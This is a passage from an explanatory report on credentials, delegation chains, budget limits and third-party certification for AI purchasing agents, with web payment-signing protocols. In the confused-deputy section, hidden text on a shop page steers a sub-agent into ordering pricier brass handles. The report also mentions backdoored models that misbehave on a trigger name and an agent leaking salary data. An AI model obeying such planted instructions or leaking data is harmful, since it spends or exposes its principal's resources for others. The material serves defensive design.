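where *C* is the set of credentials, *π* the proof that the sub-agent holds the right keys, *Δ* the ordered chain of grants, *P* the shop's policy and *S* recent information on cancelled credentials. A missing or widened grant makes the result false. The shop doesn't need the marketplace's server to issue anything, but it has to decide whose signature it will accept at the start of the chain.

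**Capability-style credentials** build the narrowing into the mathematics. The best-known are Macaroons, which use a function called HMAC to combine a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. The marketplace picks a secret key *k* and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, serial number)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "total at most €5,000")
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 18:00")

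It gives the purchasing agent the serial number, the two conditions and *s*₂. The agent can then add a condition for its sub-agent without contacting anyone:

*s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "only drawer runners")

The sub-agent receives *s*₃ and can add further conditions. To remove "only drawer runners", it would need *s*₂, which it can't compute from *s*₃. Adding "total at most €8,000" doesn't give it more authority, because every condition has to hold. To check an order, the marketplace starts from *k*, recomputes the codes and compares the last one with the code submitted with the order.

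Only someone with *k* can do that check, so Macaroons suit a marketplace better than a group of unrelated shops. Biscuits, a newer format, use public-key signatures, so any shop with the marketplace's public key can verify them. Cancelling a credential is harder with either format than with token exchange, because the marketplace may not know how many narrowed copies exist. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, which reduces the damage if the cancellation comes late.

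**Signed mandates** record the purchase as well as the permission. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South describes it, the manager's instruction to buy runners and handles for at most €5,000 before 18:00 becomes a signed Intent Mandate. When a sub-agent finds 500 pairs of runners at €6.40, the manager signs a Cart Mandate for exactly that purchase. If she has authorised purchases in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate for her, provided the purchase meets the Intent Mandate's conditions precisely.

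AP2 is the most useful of these designs in a dispute about what the manager agreed to buy. If she signed the cart, the shop can show that she approved 500 pairs at €6.40. If the agent generated the cart, the shop can show only that the purchase fitted her instruction, which leaves more room for argument when the instruction was vague.

### Two valid limits can add up to €10,000

Each sub-agent holds a valid token with a €5,000 limit. If both spend the full amount, they exceed the manager's €5,000 limit by €5,000, even though no one has forged or widened a token. The narrowing rule compares each token with its parent, but nobody has compared the two sub-agents' tokens with each other.

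The purchasing agent could split the budget and give each sub-agent €2,500. Together they then can't overspend, but the split may block good purchases. If the runners cost €3,200 and the handles €1,500, the manager can afford both, but the sub-agent buying the runners can't place its order.

A shared counter is more flexible, but it can allow overspending if both sub-agents check it before either purchase is recorded. Suppose the handles cost €2,800 and the runners €3,200. At 15:00 both sub-agents check how much money is left, and the counter shows each of them €5,000. Each sees that its own purchase fits and places the order. When the counter records the purchases a moment later, they total €6,000, which is €1,000 more than was available.

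To prevent this, the counter has to check and reserve the money in one indivisible step. It accepts a new order of *x* euros only if

spent + reserved + *x* ≤ 5,000,

and it finishes with one order before it looks at the next. The runner sub-agent reserves €3,200, which leaves €1,800. The handle sub-agent then asks for €2,800, and the counter refuses. If the runner shop turns out to have no stock, the counter releases the €3,200 and the handle sub-agent can try again. In their survey of access control for agents, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps track of budgets. Its guarantee, too, assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

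*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) builds a payment process around such reservations. The agent never holds a credential that can move money. To buy the runners, it proposes the payment, and the system computes a fingerprint of the exact details, including the payer, payee, amount, currency and expiry. The system checks the agent's authority and the company's policy, then reserves the €3,200. If the payment is unusual, for example because the payee is new, someone with the authority to make that payment has to approve the exact fingerprint. The system issues a credential only after these steps, and that credential works once, for this payment only.

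The software that passes the payment to the bank computes the fingerprint again from the actual payment instruction. If the amount or account has changed, the fingerprints differ and the payment stops. If the bank doesn't answer, the software must check whether the payment went through before it tries again. The same check is needed before the €3,200 is released from the counter, because the first payment may have gone through despite the timeout.

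The design deals properly with the €10,000 problem, at least for payments that pass through it. But it comes from executives of ChainIT, the company behind the system, who acknowledge that existing payment networks don't universally accept its credentials. Each network would need its own connection. Purchases on credit are another difficulty. If a sub-agent orders handles with payment in thirty days, the furniture maker owes the money as soon as the shop accepts, long before any payment reaches the counter. The reservation would have to happen when the sub-agent places the order, so the shop would have to take part.

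### Crossing from one organisation to another

So far, the marketplace has both issued the tokens and accepted them. Suppose an independent shop sells the runners for less. The shop doesn't know the manager's marketplace account and has no reason to trust the marketplace's tokens. In South's example, an agent collects a customer's data from her bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, and no single identity provider covers all three.

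One solution is a second exchange, in which the agent presents its token to the independent shop's authorisation server and receives a new one that also names the manager and the agent. Alternatively, the furniture maker's login system can confirm the manager's identity to outside services, so the company can control in one place which services its agents reach. Either way, the organisations have to agree in advance to trust each other. If they share no provider, the agent can present a verifiable credential, and the shop has to decide whether it trusts the signer.

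The organisations also have to describe agents in the same way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or to show what kind of entity it is. One company's token might identify the runner sub-agent as a program, while another's might name only the deployer. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges, and proposes six sets of rules. Some reveal the full chain. Others reveal only part of it or just the current actor, which would help a furniture maker that doesn't want every shop to know which agents it uses.

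Even a token that arrives intact may be interpreted differently by the system that receives it. The manager may intend her €5,000 limit to include tax, while the independent shop applies it to prices before tax. At a tax rate of 20%, she could end up paying €6,000. Zhou and Zhang see this as a general problem, since every system a restriction passes through has to interpret it the same way.

South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should reply with exactly how it interprets the limits. In their example, a project-management agent asks another firm's accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it takes this as permission to read two columns of one dataset, and the first agent or its user approves. This would catch the misunderstanding about tax, but the first firm still depends on the second to enforce what they agreed.

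The marketplace's counter also doesn't include what the agent spends elsewhere. If the agent buys from both the marketplace and the independent shop, the furniture maker needs a counter of its own, or one at its bank.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the handle shop adds a sentence to its product page, hidden from human visitors, telling AI agents that wardrobes require the brass version. The handle sub-agent reads the page and orders 700 brass handles at €7 each instead of the plain ones at €4. The token is valid, the shop is the right one and the €4,900 total is within the limit.

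Computer scientists call the sub-agent in this position a confused deputy. It has real authority from the manager, but someone else has misled it into using that authority for their own benefit. Agents are especially prone to this because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and language models often can't tell the manager's instructions from other text they read while working. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, warns that a compromised prompt can direct an agent to misuse any credential it holds.

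Zhou and Zhang distinguish between supplying information and having authority over a task. A product page may supply facts, such as the price of a handle, but it has no authority to change what the manager asked for. A system that follows this principle has to track where each piece of information came from and what that source may influence.

The problem can arise without an attacker. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The agent can read salary data because its owner can, so when a colleague asks about salaries, it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. The agent should use only the permissions that all members of the channel share. South found no standard way to enforce this limit, although detailed access rules can partly do so.

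If the shops and the marketplace do their checks, they can use credentials to stop an order at 18:05, an order at a shop outside the audience, or a sub-agent's attempt to raise its own limit to €8,000. But credentials can't show why the agent chose the brass handles or whether the manager would have wanted them.

Narrower authority does reduce the damage. The manager could cap the price at €4.50 per handle, and a sub-agent that only reads catalogues doesn't need permission to order. She could also approve each cart herself, but she may miss the word "brass". Some systems keep credentials in a vault and let the agent use them only by reference. This makes the credentials harder to steal, but a confused agent can still use the vault to pay for the wrong handles.

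South points out that an agent bypasses all these controls if it operates the marketplace's website through the manager's logged-in browser, so credentials don't help in that case.

### What is in use

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens and OpenID Connect logins | In wide use |
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard since 2020, with few rules for chains |
| Macaroons and Biscuits | Working software, poorly integrated with web standards |
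| Agent Payments Protocol | Protocol launched by Google in 2025 |
| Proposals by McGuinness, by Prasad and colleagues, and in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* | Internet-Drafts from 2026 |
| South and colleagues' three credentials, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* and Saavedra Martinez's grants | Proposals in papers |
| Blackburn and colleagues' payment process | Design by the company that offers it |

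An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and many never become standards. South and colleagues also presented their case at the machine-learning conference ICML in a position paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*. Position papers mainly present arguments rather than experiments.

Current systems for granting authority to agents work best inside one organisation, with the user present. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth between the agent and the server that offers a tool. When that server has to log in to another service, South found that developers often build their own solution. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems for agents, but these work together only to a limited extent.

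*AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried an explicit chain of delegation that others could verify. The manager's marketplace could issue all the tokens in this example today, but an independent shop would have to agree on a format with the marketplace before it could check the whole chain.

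## Certifying what an agent is and how it behaves

A complete chain of delegation shows the handle shop that the purchasing manager authorised an order, but not whether her agent buys sensibly. An agent tricked by hidden text on a product page into ordering brass handles will still have valid credentials. A certifier could examine the agent in advance and sign a certificate stating the findings. The furniture maker could check the certificate before subscribing to the agent, and the shop could check it before shipping on credit.

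### What a certifier can check

Chan and colleagues suggest that such a certificate could cover things such as the tools an agent can use, its capabilities, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. Capabilities matter because a strong agent may be better at tricking a weak one, so a user might let her agent deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

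How much the shop can rely on a claim depends on how the certifier can check it. Some checks use a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint used in attestation.

| Claim about | Example | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The furniture maker controls this agent | Company register, identity documents, proof of the private key | The papers may hide the real owner |
| Composition | The agent runs a certain model version with certain instructions and tools | Hashes, or attestation by the machine | The check covers only the parts the certifier can see, when it looks |
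| Behaviour | The agent stays within its budget and ignores hidden instructions | Tests, audits of its logs, record of past incidents | The certifier sees only a sample of situations |

Claims about control usually give the strongest assurance, because a company register or a bank has already recorded the relevant facts, which seldom change quickly. The certifier can check an agent's composition exactly by comparing hashes, but a match doesn't show what the parts will do together. Claims about behaviour are predictions, because the certifier observes the agent in some situations and infers what it will do in others.

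That inference can be weak. If the agent overspends on a fraction *p* of its tasks, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without overspending is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. So after 300 clean tests, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that the agent overspends on fewer than 1% of tasks. But the purchasing agent completes 5,000 tasks a year, so a 1% rate would mean 50 bad orders. To rule out a rate above one bad order a year with the same confidence, the certifier would need about 15,000 clean tests.

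Even this assumes that the tests resemble real orders, and a dishonest shop will look for an unusual page that no one tested. A record of past incidents comes from real orders, but it includes only the failures that someone noticed, and a new version of the agent has no record.

Chan and colleagues therefore argue that a certificate should contain only claims that someone can feasibly verify, because other claims may create a false sense of security. Some checks are possible but invasive. To certify that no one has tricked an agent with hidden instructions, an auditor may have to read its logs, which reveal the furniture maker's suppliers and prices. How to analyse such logs without exposing them is an open problem.

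A certifier could instead audit companies, for example by confirming that a cloud company runs only agents that have passed certain tests. This is less work than certifying every agent, but it may achieve little if many users modify and run their own agents.

### A certifier at work

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how a certifier might do this. Its authors include a former acting head of the US regulator for national banks and staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The paper is a working draft, and the next step they describe is to try the method on real deployments. They designed the method for banks but think it could work elsewhere if experts adapt the categories, so it can also be used for the purchasing agent.

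The certifier starts with the scope. It assesses the agent as the furniture maker has set it up, because the same product is far riskier with a company's money than in a test environment. Hsu and colleagues write the scope as *S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*). For the purchasing agent, these could be:

- *T*, its autonomy: it completes purchases alone but asks the manager about anything unusual.
- *O*, its setting: it buys furniture hardware from shops in the European Union.
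- *A*⁺, its permitted actions: it may read catalogues, request quotes and place orders for up to €5,000 in total.
- *A*⁻, its prohibited actions: it may not change suppliers' bank details or pass its credentials to other agents.
- *C*, its controls: it has a shared spending counter, narrow access tokens and a log that it can't alter.

If the agent starts buying company cars, the certificate no longer applies.

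Next, the certifier collects evidence and compares the furniture maker's documents with the live settings. For example, the written policy may allow a sub-agent only to read catalogues, while its access token also lets it place orders. The certifier records such conflicts and the source of each fact, since a setting it measured deserves more trust than one the owner described.

The certifier then tests the agent on routine orders and on cases designed to make it fail. A product page might contain hidden instructions, a price might change at checkout, or the payment system might not respond. The certifier repeats each test because a language model can respond differently to the same task. It also sets minimum results before testing. An agent that tries to change a supplier's bank details fails, regardless of its average score.

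Checking the claim about autonomy also requires testing the manager. If she approves every unusual purchase within two seconds, the agent is effectively working alone. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. The certifier can also insert harmless but wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the manager catches.

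How trustworthy the signature is depends on who did this work. At Level 1, the company compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the company tests its own agent, and at Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get their own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If a qualified outsider has tested everything except the controls, which the company has only described, the overall level is min(3, 3, 3, 1) = 1. This stops a company from using strong evidence in one area to hide weak evidence in another.

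Finally, the certifier adds an expiry date and a list of changes that would void the certificate sooner. The expiry date is one month away in both of the paper's examples. The list would normally include a new use, a more consequential action, the removal of an important control, a new owner, new ways to delegate, and any change to the model that could alter the behaviour the certifier tested.

### One week after issue

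Suppose the certifier signs on 1 March, and on 8 March the deployer switches to a newer version of the model. The furniture maker still controls the agent, and the tools and limits are the same, but every test result comes from the old model. The new one may be better at reading catalogues and worse at ignoring hidden instructions, and nobody can tell without testing it. In a similar example by Hsu and colleagues, a bank's certificate is suspended until someone has retested the agent.

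Now suppose the deployer keeps the old model, but on 8 March the furniture maker gives the agent a tool for editing supplier records, including bank details. This invalidates the certificate, because its scope prohibits editing those records. If the furniture maker wants a new certificate with a wider scope, the certifier may be able to reuse its results on reading prices. It would have to repeat the tests with hidden instructions, because an instruction that could previously cause a bad order could now redirect a payment. Researchers do not yet know which changes require a full retest and which require only a partial one.

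Other changes are harder to notice:

| Change after a week | Control | Composition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Still valid | Changed | Needs new tests |
| New tool | Still valid | Changed | Needs at least some new tests |
| Provider alters a hosted model but keeps its name | Still valid | Changed, but the record looks the same | Test results are out of date |
| Agent stores false information in its memory | Still valid | Depends on whether the hash includes memory | May have changed |
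| Another company buys the furniture maker | Needs a new check | Still valid | Probably the same, if the settings are |

Retesting could become a lot of work. The deployer has 2,000 customers, so one model update would void 2,000 certificates on the same day. If each retest takes half a day, redoing them all would take 1,000 working days, and the next update may arrive before the work is done.

Hsu and colleagues propose certifying the deployer's platform separately. An assessor would verify that the platform's software prevents every agent on it from exceeding certain limits, and each customer's certificate would refer to that result. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the platform's certificate covers only containment, so an agent can stay within the limits and still buy the wrong handles. If the platform's certificate is wrong, every certificate that depends on it is void too.

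### Tying a certificate to the model and tools

Detecting a new tool doesn't have to wait for the next audit. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tool list:

*h* = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each time the agent requests access, the service computes *h* from the agent's current tools and compares it with the value in the certificate. After the furniture maker adds the supplier-record tool, the two values differ and the service denies the request.

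The check adds little delay. On an Apple M2 computer, verifying a chain of certificates took 97 microseconds (about 0.1 milliseconds). The measured times of all the steps, including writing a log entry, add up to 0.62 milliseconds per tool call. In a live trial with five agents and real calls to Claude models, the overhead was higher, at about 10 milliseconds for seven tool calls, or 1.4 milliseconds each. The whole job took about a minute, so even this overhead hardly matters. The system also caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, including an added tool and a swapped model. This shows that the checks work as intended, but Zhou, who works for a technology company, designed both the attacks and the defence.

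A matching hash doesn't show that an agent is safe. The agent that orders brass handles has the same model and tools, and so the same hash, before and after it reads the hidden text. Zhou's system could help an investigator trace such an attack afterwards, but would not prevent it. The hash deliberately leaves out the agent's memory, so false information stored there doesn't change the hash. If the agent has a tool for running code, the hash shows that it can run code but not what code it will write. For tools whose code is secret, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash.

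The tool list may be sensitive, because a competitor could learn from it how the furniture maker works. A different signature scheme lets the agent prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Verifying such a proof took 13.8 milliseconds, much slower than 97 microseconds but fast enough for an order.

An agent could also present a certificate for one model and secretly run another. To catch this, an auditor can run the named model again on the recorded input and compare the two outputs, provided the model gives roughly the same output each time. Zhou tested this repeatability on nine models from seven providers, running each of 100 prompts ten times with the randomness setting at zero. The paper reports 5,400 calls, although this design would need 9,000. The score was the share of positions at which two outputs had the same character.

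Outputs from two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average similarity score of 0.987, compared with 0.169 for two runs of Kimi K2.5 and 0.114 for outputs from different models. A low score is therefore good evidence against an agent's claim to run Haiku, but almost no evidence against a claim to run Kimi. The scoring method is partly responsible, because one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical answers can score badly. At the best single cut-off, 0.146, the pass rate for pairs from the same model was 57 percentage points higher than for pairs from different models. A perfect test would have a gap of 100 points.

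Zhou also trained hidden misbehaviour into three small open models, and comparing outputs detected the altered versions at least 90% of the time in every configuration. Subtler alterations might escape detection, because even after 500 matching comparisons the auditor can conclude, with 99% confidence, only that the secret model differs noticeably on fewer than about 0.9% of similar prompts. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular supplier's name could easily stay below that rate.

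If the auditor can't rerun the sub-agent that searched the catalogues, rerunning the purchasing agent shows only that it processed the search results faithfully, not that the results were true.

### Proving which program ran

Attestation would answer the question about the model more directly, but Zhou notes that most services that sell access to language models don't offer the necessary hardware. Attestation also requires trusting the company that made the chip.

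A zero-knowledge proof shows that a program produced a certain result without revealing the private data it used. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these proofs to identify an agent by its code. The owner registers a hash of the agent's program on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can rewrite. Someone who steals the agent's private key can't use it with a different program, because the proofs would fail.

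The agent first proves that a picture of its operator's face is close enough to a stored one, and then that its settings match the registered hash. For each exchange after that, it proves that the registered program processed the exchange. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a step.

Generating the proofs on an Apple M1 computer took over two and a half minutes in total: 15 seconds for the face, 31 seconds for the settings, and 38 to 40 seconds for each of three exchanges. Checking a proof took 14 to 93 milliseconds. A furniture maker could accept the delay in generating proofs when it signs a large supply contract, but could hardly accept it for a sub-agent that looks through forty catalogues.

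The language model runs on another company's server, outside the proof. Lin and colleagues add a technique that can prove an answer came from a particular company's server, such as OpenAI's. This rules out a forged answer, but it doesn't establish which version of the model produced it or whether the answer was sensible. (Zhou, comparing the two systems, describes Lin and colleagues' system as proving the model's entire computation, but their own tests did not do this.) The proof of the face starts from a picture that the device supplies, so the owner still has to trust the camera and the software behind it. A program registered with a bug will also still run with that bug.

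### A common format

If every certifier records its findings differently, the handle shop needs separate software for each. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format based on X.509, the certificate format browsers use to verify a website's identity. A certificate for the purchasing agent would name the furniture maker as its owner, list what the agent may do, limit how far it can delegate, and give it a trust level from 0 to 4.

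The agent needs level 3 to buy and pay. Level 3 requires the owner's authorisation for these operations, but no test of how well the agent carries them out. A shop that sees "level 3: trusted" may easily assume the agent has been tested. The format also has no field for a hash of the model or tools, so the certificate would look the same after the model update on 8 March. Zhou's certificate also extends X.509, and a certifier could in principle combine the two.

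Software that doesn't recognise the new fields still accepts the certificate and ignores the limits. This makes the format easier to introduce, but a shop with old software might think it had checked the agent's authority when it hadn't.

Sharif's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, so it has no endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards. The third revision appeared on 31 July 2026 and expires on 26 January 2027. Sharif works for CyberSecAI, and the format uses that company's registered number.

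### Lessons from web certificates

Websites have used certificates for about thirty years, and several of the problems with agent certificates have already appeared there. An ordinary website certificate confirms only that the applicant controls a domain name. To check this, the certifier, called a certificate authority, may ask the applicant to put a random code on the site. A scammer can therefore get a certificate for a fake shop at his own address, but not for the real shop's address.

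Extended-validation certificates, introduced in 2007, were meant to offer more assurance. Certificate authorities charged a higher price to check that a company legally existed, and browsers displayed its name in green. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll obtained such a certificate for a company he had registered in Kentucky as Stripe, Inc, which was unrelated to the well-known payments company. The authority had made no mistake, since his company existed. Users also paid little attention to the green name, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox removed it from the address bar. Agent certificates may do better on this point, because the shop's software can check a certificate's level on every order. But the software still can't determine whether the right Stripe is behind an order unless someone has specified which one to expect.

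A certifier can also lose control of its own keys. In the summer of 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the attack in July and revoked some of the certificates, but it didn't warn the public, who learned of the attack in late August after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had relied on DigiNotar's certificates and had to replace them quickly.

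Google had never been DigiNotar's customer, but browsers trusted many authorities, and any of them could issue a certificate for any website. An attacker only had to break into the least secure one. A shop that accepts agent certificates from twenty certifiers would have the same problem. It could reduce the risk by limiting what it accepts from each one, for instance by trusting a Dutch certifier only for Dutch companies.

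Public certificate logs were largely a response to DigiNotar. Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to logs that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. Chrome has required all new certificates to be logged since 2018. Google can search these logs for certificates that it never requested. With a similar log for agents, the furniture maker could discover that a swindler had obtained a certificate in its name. But competitors could also see how many agents it runs and perhaps what they do, unless the log hid those details. A log works best for claims about who controls an agent, because the furniture maker knows which agents it owns. Nobody can tell from a log entry whether the certifier tested an agent properly.

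Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in 2015, showed how to make certificates common. It issues them for free, software requests and renews them automatically, and sponsors and donors pay the costs. It soon became the largest certificate authority on the web. A certifier of agents could copy this model for checking that an agent holds a private key or that its tool list matches a hash, because software can do those checks alone. But people who understand purchasing have to design the tests for a purchasing agent and judge the results, and someone has to pay them.

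### Who could certify agents, and who would pay

The developer of the model knows it best but doesn't see how the furniture maker has set up its agent. The deployer can see the setup, but it wants to sell subscriptions. An audit firm or a security company would be more independent, and a non-profit or an industry body perhaps more so. An insurer that covers losses from bad orders has its own money at stake, so it has good reason to test carefully, but also to refuse new kinds of agents for which there is no data on past losses.

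If the deployer pays for certification, the certifier's customer is the company it is supposed to judge. Suppose one certifier charges €9,000 and rejects one agent in three, while another charges €6,000 and rejects one in twenty. Most deployers will choose the second. A shop dealing with the agent sees a valid certificate either way and may not know which certifier is stricter. The strict certifier loses business until it closes or lowers its standards.

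A deployer that customers distrust also has much more reason to apply for a certificate than one with an excellent reputation, which can win customers anyway. This may help explain why websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without one.

Certifiers can be disciplined. In 2018, Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting certificates from Symantec, until then one of the largest certificate authorities, because it had repeatedly broken the rules. This worked because a few browser makers decided which certificates nearly everyone's browser would accept. Online marketplaces or payment companies could play this role for agents, though that would give them considerable power over which agents can do business.

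They would also find it harder to prove that a certifier had done bad work. If a stranger holds a certificate for Google's website, the certificate is plainly wrong. But if a certified agent orders the wrong handles, the certifier can reply that this was one of the rare failures its tests allowed for. Someone would have to collect results from many agents to show that those approved by one certifier fail more often than those approved by another.

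Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, assessors could test agents on a hidden set of tasks that changes regularly, so deployers couldn't train their agents to pass. Because every agent would face the same environment, a shop could compare the results. The scheme leaves open questions about assessors' independence, including what qualifies an assessor, which conflicts of interest should exclude one, and whether a central registry should recheck a sample of each assessor's work.

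Relying parties could pay instead, for example through a small fee on each marketplace order. The certifier would then answer to the shops that bear the losses. But a shop benefits from careful testing even if it doesn't pay, so the marketplace would have to make the fee compulsory.

If enough shops give certified agents better terms, deployers would have a reason to build safer agents, which could raise standards. Chan and colleagues expect demand for certificates to be highest in government and in regulated fields such as health care, where software often has to meet quality standards already. In other cases it is easier to check the work than the agent. A company that hires a coding agent can test the agent's code, and the shop can phone the purchasing office to confirm an order for €5,600 worth of hinges.

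## Checking, refusing and revoking certificates at the point of use

A certificate protects a shop only if the shop checks it, and the shop can't phone the purchasing office about every order. Suppose that at 15:10 the runner sub-agent sends the runner shop a signed order for 500 pairs of drawer runners at €6.40 each, a total of €3,200 due in thirty days. The shop's software has a second or two to decide what to do.

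### One order from arrival to log

The software checks the signature first, because until it passes, the rest of the message could have come from anyone. It confirms that the sub-agent's key signed this exact order, and that the signature is recent and hasn't appeared before. Then it checks who issued the certificate, whether the certificate has expired, and whether the certifier has revoked it. That last check requires fresh information from the certifier.

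Next, the software checks the delegation. It follows the grants from the purchasing manager to the purchasing agent, then to the sub-agent, and compares the order with the last grant. The order is for runners, from the right shop, before 18:00 and below €5,000, so it passes.

The manager's permission doesn't oblige the shop to sell, so the software finally applies the shop's own rules. It can do more than accept or refuse:

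| Result of the checks | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Everything is valid, and the customer pays in advance | Accept the order |
| Everything is valid, but a new customer wants €3,200 of credit | Hold the stock and ask the purchasing manager to confirm |
| The shop can't reach the server that has the key or the certificate's status | Offer what any unknown visitor gets, such as browsing and payment in advance |
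| The signature is wrong, the certifier has revoked the certificate, or the order exceeds the grant | Refuse the order |

If the shop asks the manager to confirm an order, it should use contact details from the certificate or the shop's own records, because an attacker who has taken over the sub-agent could put their own phone number in the order.

The shop then logs the signed order, the credentials, its decision and the rule it applied. It also needs to log when it last learned the certificate's status. If the furniture maker revokes the certificate at 15:30 and later disowns the order, the shop can show that the certificate was still good at 15:10.

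### Web Bot Auth: signing web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for the signature step. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. In the case of the purchasing agent:

1. The deployer publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When an agent requests a page from the shop, its software signs at least the shop's domain name, the address where the deployer publishes its keys, and the times when the signature starts and expires. It sends the signature with the request.
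3. The shop, or a company that handles web traffic for it, downloads the key file and finds the matching key.
4. It verifies the signature and keeps a copy of the file for later requests.

The result can be "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means that the shop couldn't get enough information to decide, for example because the deployer's website was down. Meunier and Major advise shops to treat an unverified result as one signal among others, since it doesn't show that the sender is dishonest. They say the same about a request with no signature, which could come from a person or a program.

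A verified signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. If the deployer uses one address for its whole product, the agents of all 2,000 customers look the same to the shop. The protocol leaves delegation to other standards, so the shop still has to check the manager's grant separately. A swindler can also publish keys on his own website and start again at a new address when shops block the old one. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say the protocol is for honest clients that want shops to recognise them.

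The minimum signature is also too weak for purchases because it doesn't cover the contents of the request. Someone who gets hold of the sub-agent's signed request for a catalogue page could attach the same signature to an order for 5,000 runners. The shop's check would succeed until the signature expired, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. A shop that takes orders from agents should demand a signature that also covers the page, the type of request and a hash of the order. It can ask the agent to include a random number too, and refuse any number it has seen before.

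### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

With Web Bot Auth alone, the shop itself has to decide whether to trust the deployer's website. In Visa's protocol for card purchases, Visa vouches for agents by approving them and keeping a registry of them, and shops or their infrastructure providers check signatures against that registry, according to VentureBeat.

Suppose the purchasing agent is buying €300 worth of handles by card. According to Eco, a payments company, the agent signs its request and tags it as either browsing or a payment that the user has authorised. The shop can then let the agent read many product pages but apply stricter checks to the payment.

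According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop uses the request it received to reconstruct the exact text the agent should have signed, then verifies the signature with the agent's public key. Further signatures can cover customer data, such as whether the customer already has an account at the shop, and optional payment details.

The shop's confidence therefore depends on how carefully Visa approves agents. The initial specifications apply only to Visa's network, although they follow Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare is also working with Mastercard and American Express on agent authentication based on Web Bot Auth, according to Digital Transactions.

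### Adoption in late 2026

Several large companies already sign their requests. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, lists Google, Shopify, Amazon's browser for agents and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The standard for signing requests is unfinished, and became a working-group document at the Internet Engineering Task Force only on 1 September 2026. CHEQ's list doesn't show what share of agents' requests are signed. According to Prosopo (2026), which also sells bot protection, few organisations have measured how much of their traffic comes from agents.

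Payment companies have published more figures, but most are counts of participants. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live use in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months. In November, over 140 shops, payment companies and other participants joined Visa's testing programme, alongside more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets, according to The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance*. More than 85 of the new participants and 40 of the issuers were in Europe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026).

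Agents have made some real transactions. The Paypers reports that the payment company Worldline completed purchases by agents in several European markets in the summer of 2026, and that agents in a pilot by Visa and Billtrust paid approved invoices through suppliers' websites.

Agents still account for a small share of purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in a year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive called its agent business "very small" and expected it to stay that way through 2027. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of worldwide e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. Neither figure measures how many of those agents presented a credential that a shop could check.

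### Shops and banks as enforcers

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose that shops, banks and other services refuse agents without identifiers. If enough do, people will choose agents that have identifiers. A bank, for example, could accept payment instructions only from agents whose identifiers come from deployers it trusts and confirm that the agents may make payments.

Shops and banks have their own reasons to do this, since they lose money to fraud and want to know which customer to restrict when something goes wrong. But if every useful service required an approved deployer, users might have to accept that deployer's prices and surveillance. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest requiring identifiers mainly for dangerous tools, such as those of laboratories that handle pathogens. They also suggest leaving access open and considering compliance when deciding how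 much a user owes for harm her agent causes.

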